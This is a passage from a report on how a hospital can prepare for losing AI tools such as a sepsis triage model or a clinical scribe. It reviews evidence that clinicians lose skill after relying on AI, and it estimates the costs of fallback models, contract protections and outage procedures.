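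Critics doubt that AI caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or rushing might explain the fall. The real rise was probably larger, because the later count leaves out each centre's first 100 examinations after AI arrived. Osmani also finds it hard to believe that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. In their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

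The workload objection is a good one, but a hospital planning for an outage faces the same drop whichever explanation is right, because nurses who lose their triage tool will have more work at the same time.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

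The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Ordinary learning over two years could also have hidden some loss of skill, and the count excludes the smallest growths.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, staff perform worst in the first hours of an outage, when they are still used to having help, and improve if it continues.

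Other evidence is thin. In the writing experiment *Borrowed or kept?*, participants told to adopt AI output reasoned worse without it twenty minutes later than people who had never used it, but participants who had to commit to their own position first did not reason worse. Some training studies suggest the opposite. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees who learned to stitch kidney wounds with AI guidance still did better than the control group when tested without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better colonoscopy quality among doctors who had trained with AI, but they assessed only six doctors. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) rates the evidence of lost skill as an early signal that rests on single or weakly designed studies. None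 of this research concerns triage nurses.

Staff turnover could matter more than fading skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses "never-skilling" to mean failing to develop an ability because AI does the work through which people would normally learn it. If 15% of the triage nurses leave each year, after four years 48% of the team will have joined since the tool arrived, and some of them may never have looked for sepsis without it.

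The hospital can protect these skills with fairly little effort. In one of the letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate measurements of performance with and without it. In triage, switching the tool off completely for training would put patients at risk. It would be better to keep the model running but hide its score until the nurse has entered a rating, and to alert a supervisor if the two differ widely. This takes a few seconds per patient and gives the hospital a continuous record of how well its nurses rate patients without the tool.

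### Which tools deserve a standby

A fallback model for the triage tool is cheap to run, because the hospital pays only when it uses the model, at about four cents per patient. The main cost is testing. If an engineer on €90,000 a year spends half of each week on it for four months, the testing costs €15,000, and it has to start again when either model is retired.

The benefit of a fallback model depends on how well nurses do without any model. Suppose they catch 80% of septic patients with a paper score, 92% with the main model and 88% with the fallback. In 44 hours of outages a year, the hospital would see about 14 septic patients, and the fallback would prevent about one missed case at triage. In a three-week suspension, it would prevent about 13. Long suspensions are therefore the main reason to test a fallback, even though short outages are much more common.

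The same reasoning gives a different answer for a scribe. Suppose 40 doctors each save half an hour a day with it. Of the 44 hours of outages, about 10.5 would fall in clinic hours, and the doctors would lose about 26 hours in total. At €80 an hour, that is roughly €2,100 a year. A second scribe contract at €100 per doctor per month would cost €48,000 a year. Even a three-week suspension would cost only about €24,000 in doctors' time. The hospital should therefore use typing as the fallback and spend its money on triage.

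Losing an AI scribe is much more serious for doctors who cannot type easily because of a disability. It also matters more at clinics that shortened appointments after introducing the scribe, so their plans should say who will lengthen them again.

### Contract terms

The hospital can ask for several protections, but it usually has to ask the integrator, which can pass on only those the provider gives it.

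| Term | What large providers normally offer | What it is worth against a government order |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of retirement | Two weeks to six months | Little, since OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for compliance reasons |
| Notice of changes to filters, routing or serving software | Generally nothing | Nothing |
| Fixed versions | Five of nine major providers document them | Nothing, since a fixed version can still be switched off |
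| Notice of a government-ordered suspension | Not covered by their retirement policies | Some, if the provider must tell customers as soon as the law allows |
| Return or deletion of data | Required in the EU for companies that process personal data for others | Uncertain, as sanctions may forbid any dealings with the customer |
| Help with leaving | About 30 days for cloud customers in the EU, by law | Uncertain, for the same reason |

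A contract cannot make a company keep serving a hospital when the company's government forbids it, but it can settle who pays when service stops. It can also let the hospital leave without a penalty, entitle it to a refund of fees, and require the integrator to keep a tested fallback ready. The fallback requirement is probably the most valuable of these terms, because one integrator can spread the cost of testing over all its customers.

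The hospital should also require the integrator to pass on any notice from the provider within a day or two. Notice of a retirement is often shorter than the four months a replacement takes, so the hospital should not lose two weeks of it because nobody forwarded an email.

A hospital should keep its own daily copy of the scores and the model names that came with them, rather than rely on a supplier to return its data. It also needs a copy of the integrator's prompt and alert thresholds, because another supplier would have to start again without them. If the integrator regards the prompt as a trade secret, a third party can hold a copy in escrow and release it if the integrator closes or can no longer provide the service.

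### One triage model, three losses

The table applies the earlier assumptions to the hypothetical hospital and also assumes that screening by hand takes a nurse five extra minutes per patient. The row on lost skill assumes that nurses have got worse by about a fifth, like the Polish doctors, and catch only 63% of septic patients. A "missed" patient is a septic patient whom triage does not flag, though a doctor may still find the sepsis later.

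| | Four hours | Three weeks | One year after permanent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients affected | 25 | 3,150 | 54,750 |
| Septic patients among them | 1 or 2 | About 158 | About 2,740 |
| Extra nurse time on paper | 2 hours | 263 hours | 4,563 hours |
| Extra missed patients, paper score | 0.15 | 19 | 329 |
| Extra missed patients, paper score and lost skill | 0.4 | 46 | Unclear, since skill may return |
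| Extra missed patients, fallback model | 0.05 | 6 | 110 |

Suppose the provider's API fails at 6 pm on a Monday. After two failed requests, the software switches to the fallback model and displays a notice to the nurses. If the fallback also fails, the screen shows "no score", never a green tick. The nurse in charge declares a downtime within ten minutes and phones the department's contacts. The nurses start scoring on paper, beginning with the people already in the waiting room. When the service returns at 10 pm, a technician replays the stored cases and then runs the 25 patients from the outage through the model for about a dollar.

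During a suspension, nobody knows how long it will last. Anthropic's customers had no end date during the June suspension, which lasted three weeks. The hospital should therefore treat any suspension as permanent from the first night. The fallback model should take over within minutes, ideally under a change plan that the regulator has already accepted. By the next morning, the planner should have checked the list for other tools that use the same model, and the integrator should have started testing a second fallback in case the first one fails.

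Without a tested fallback, the nurses would work on paper throughout the suspension, because preparing a replacement takes four months and the suspension would end long before then. Working on paper takes 12.5 extra nurse-hours a day. ELFT (2025), an NHS trust in east London, plans to suspend non-essential activities to free up resources in an emergency, and the hospital could similarly postpone routine clinics. The hospital could probably work this way for a week, but three weeks would be a strain.

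When the service returns, the hospital need not switch back immediately. The returned model may have changed; Fable 5, for example, came back with a new filter. The hospital should replay its stored cases through the model, run it for a few days with its scores hidden, and compare it with the fallback. If the fallback has done as well, the hospital can keep it and make the old model the standby.

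After a permanent withdrawal, the fallback becomes the main model, and paper is the hospital's only backup until it has tested another model. A hospital with no fallback would have to use paper for the four months needed to replace the model, and would miss about 108 more septic patients than usual. If a notified body then took three months to approve the new model, the number would rise to about 190.

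The hospital should also ask whether to replace the tool. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis model already in use, which scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The months of paper screening will show how many septic patients the nurses find without help. If they find nearly as many as the model did, the hospital could do without the model. But screening by hand takes 4,563 nurse-hours a year, which at €40 an hour costs about €182,500, slightly more than the estimated €176,500 for running an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines.
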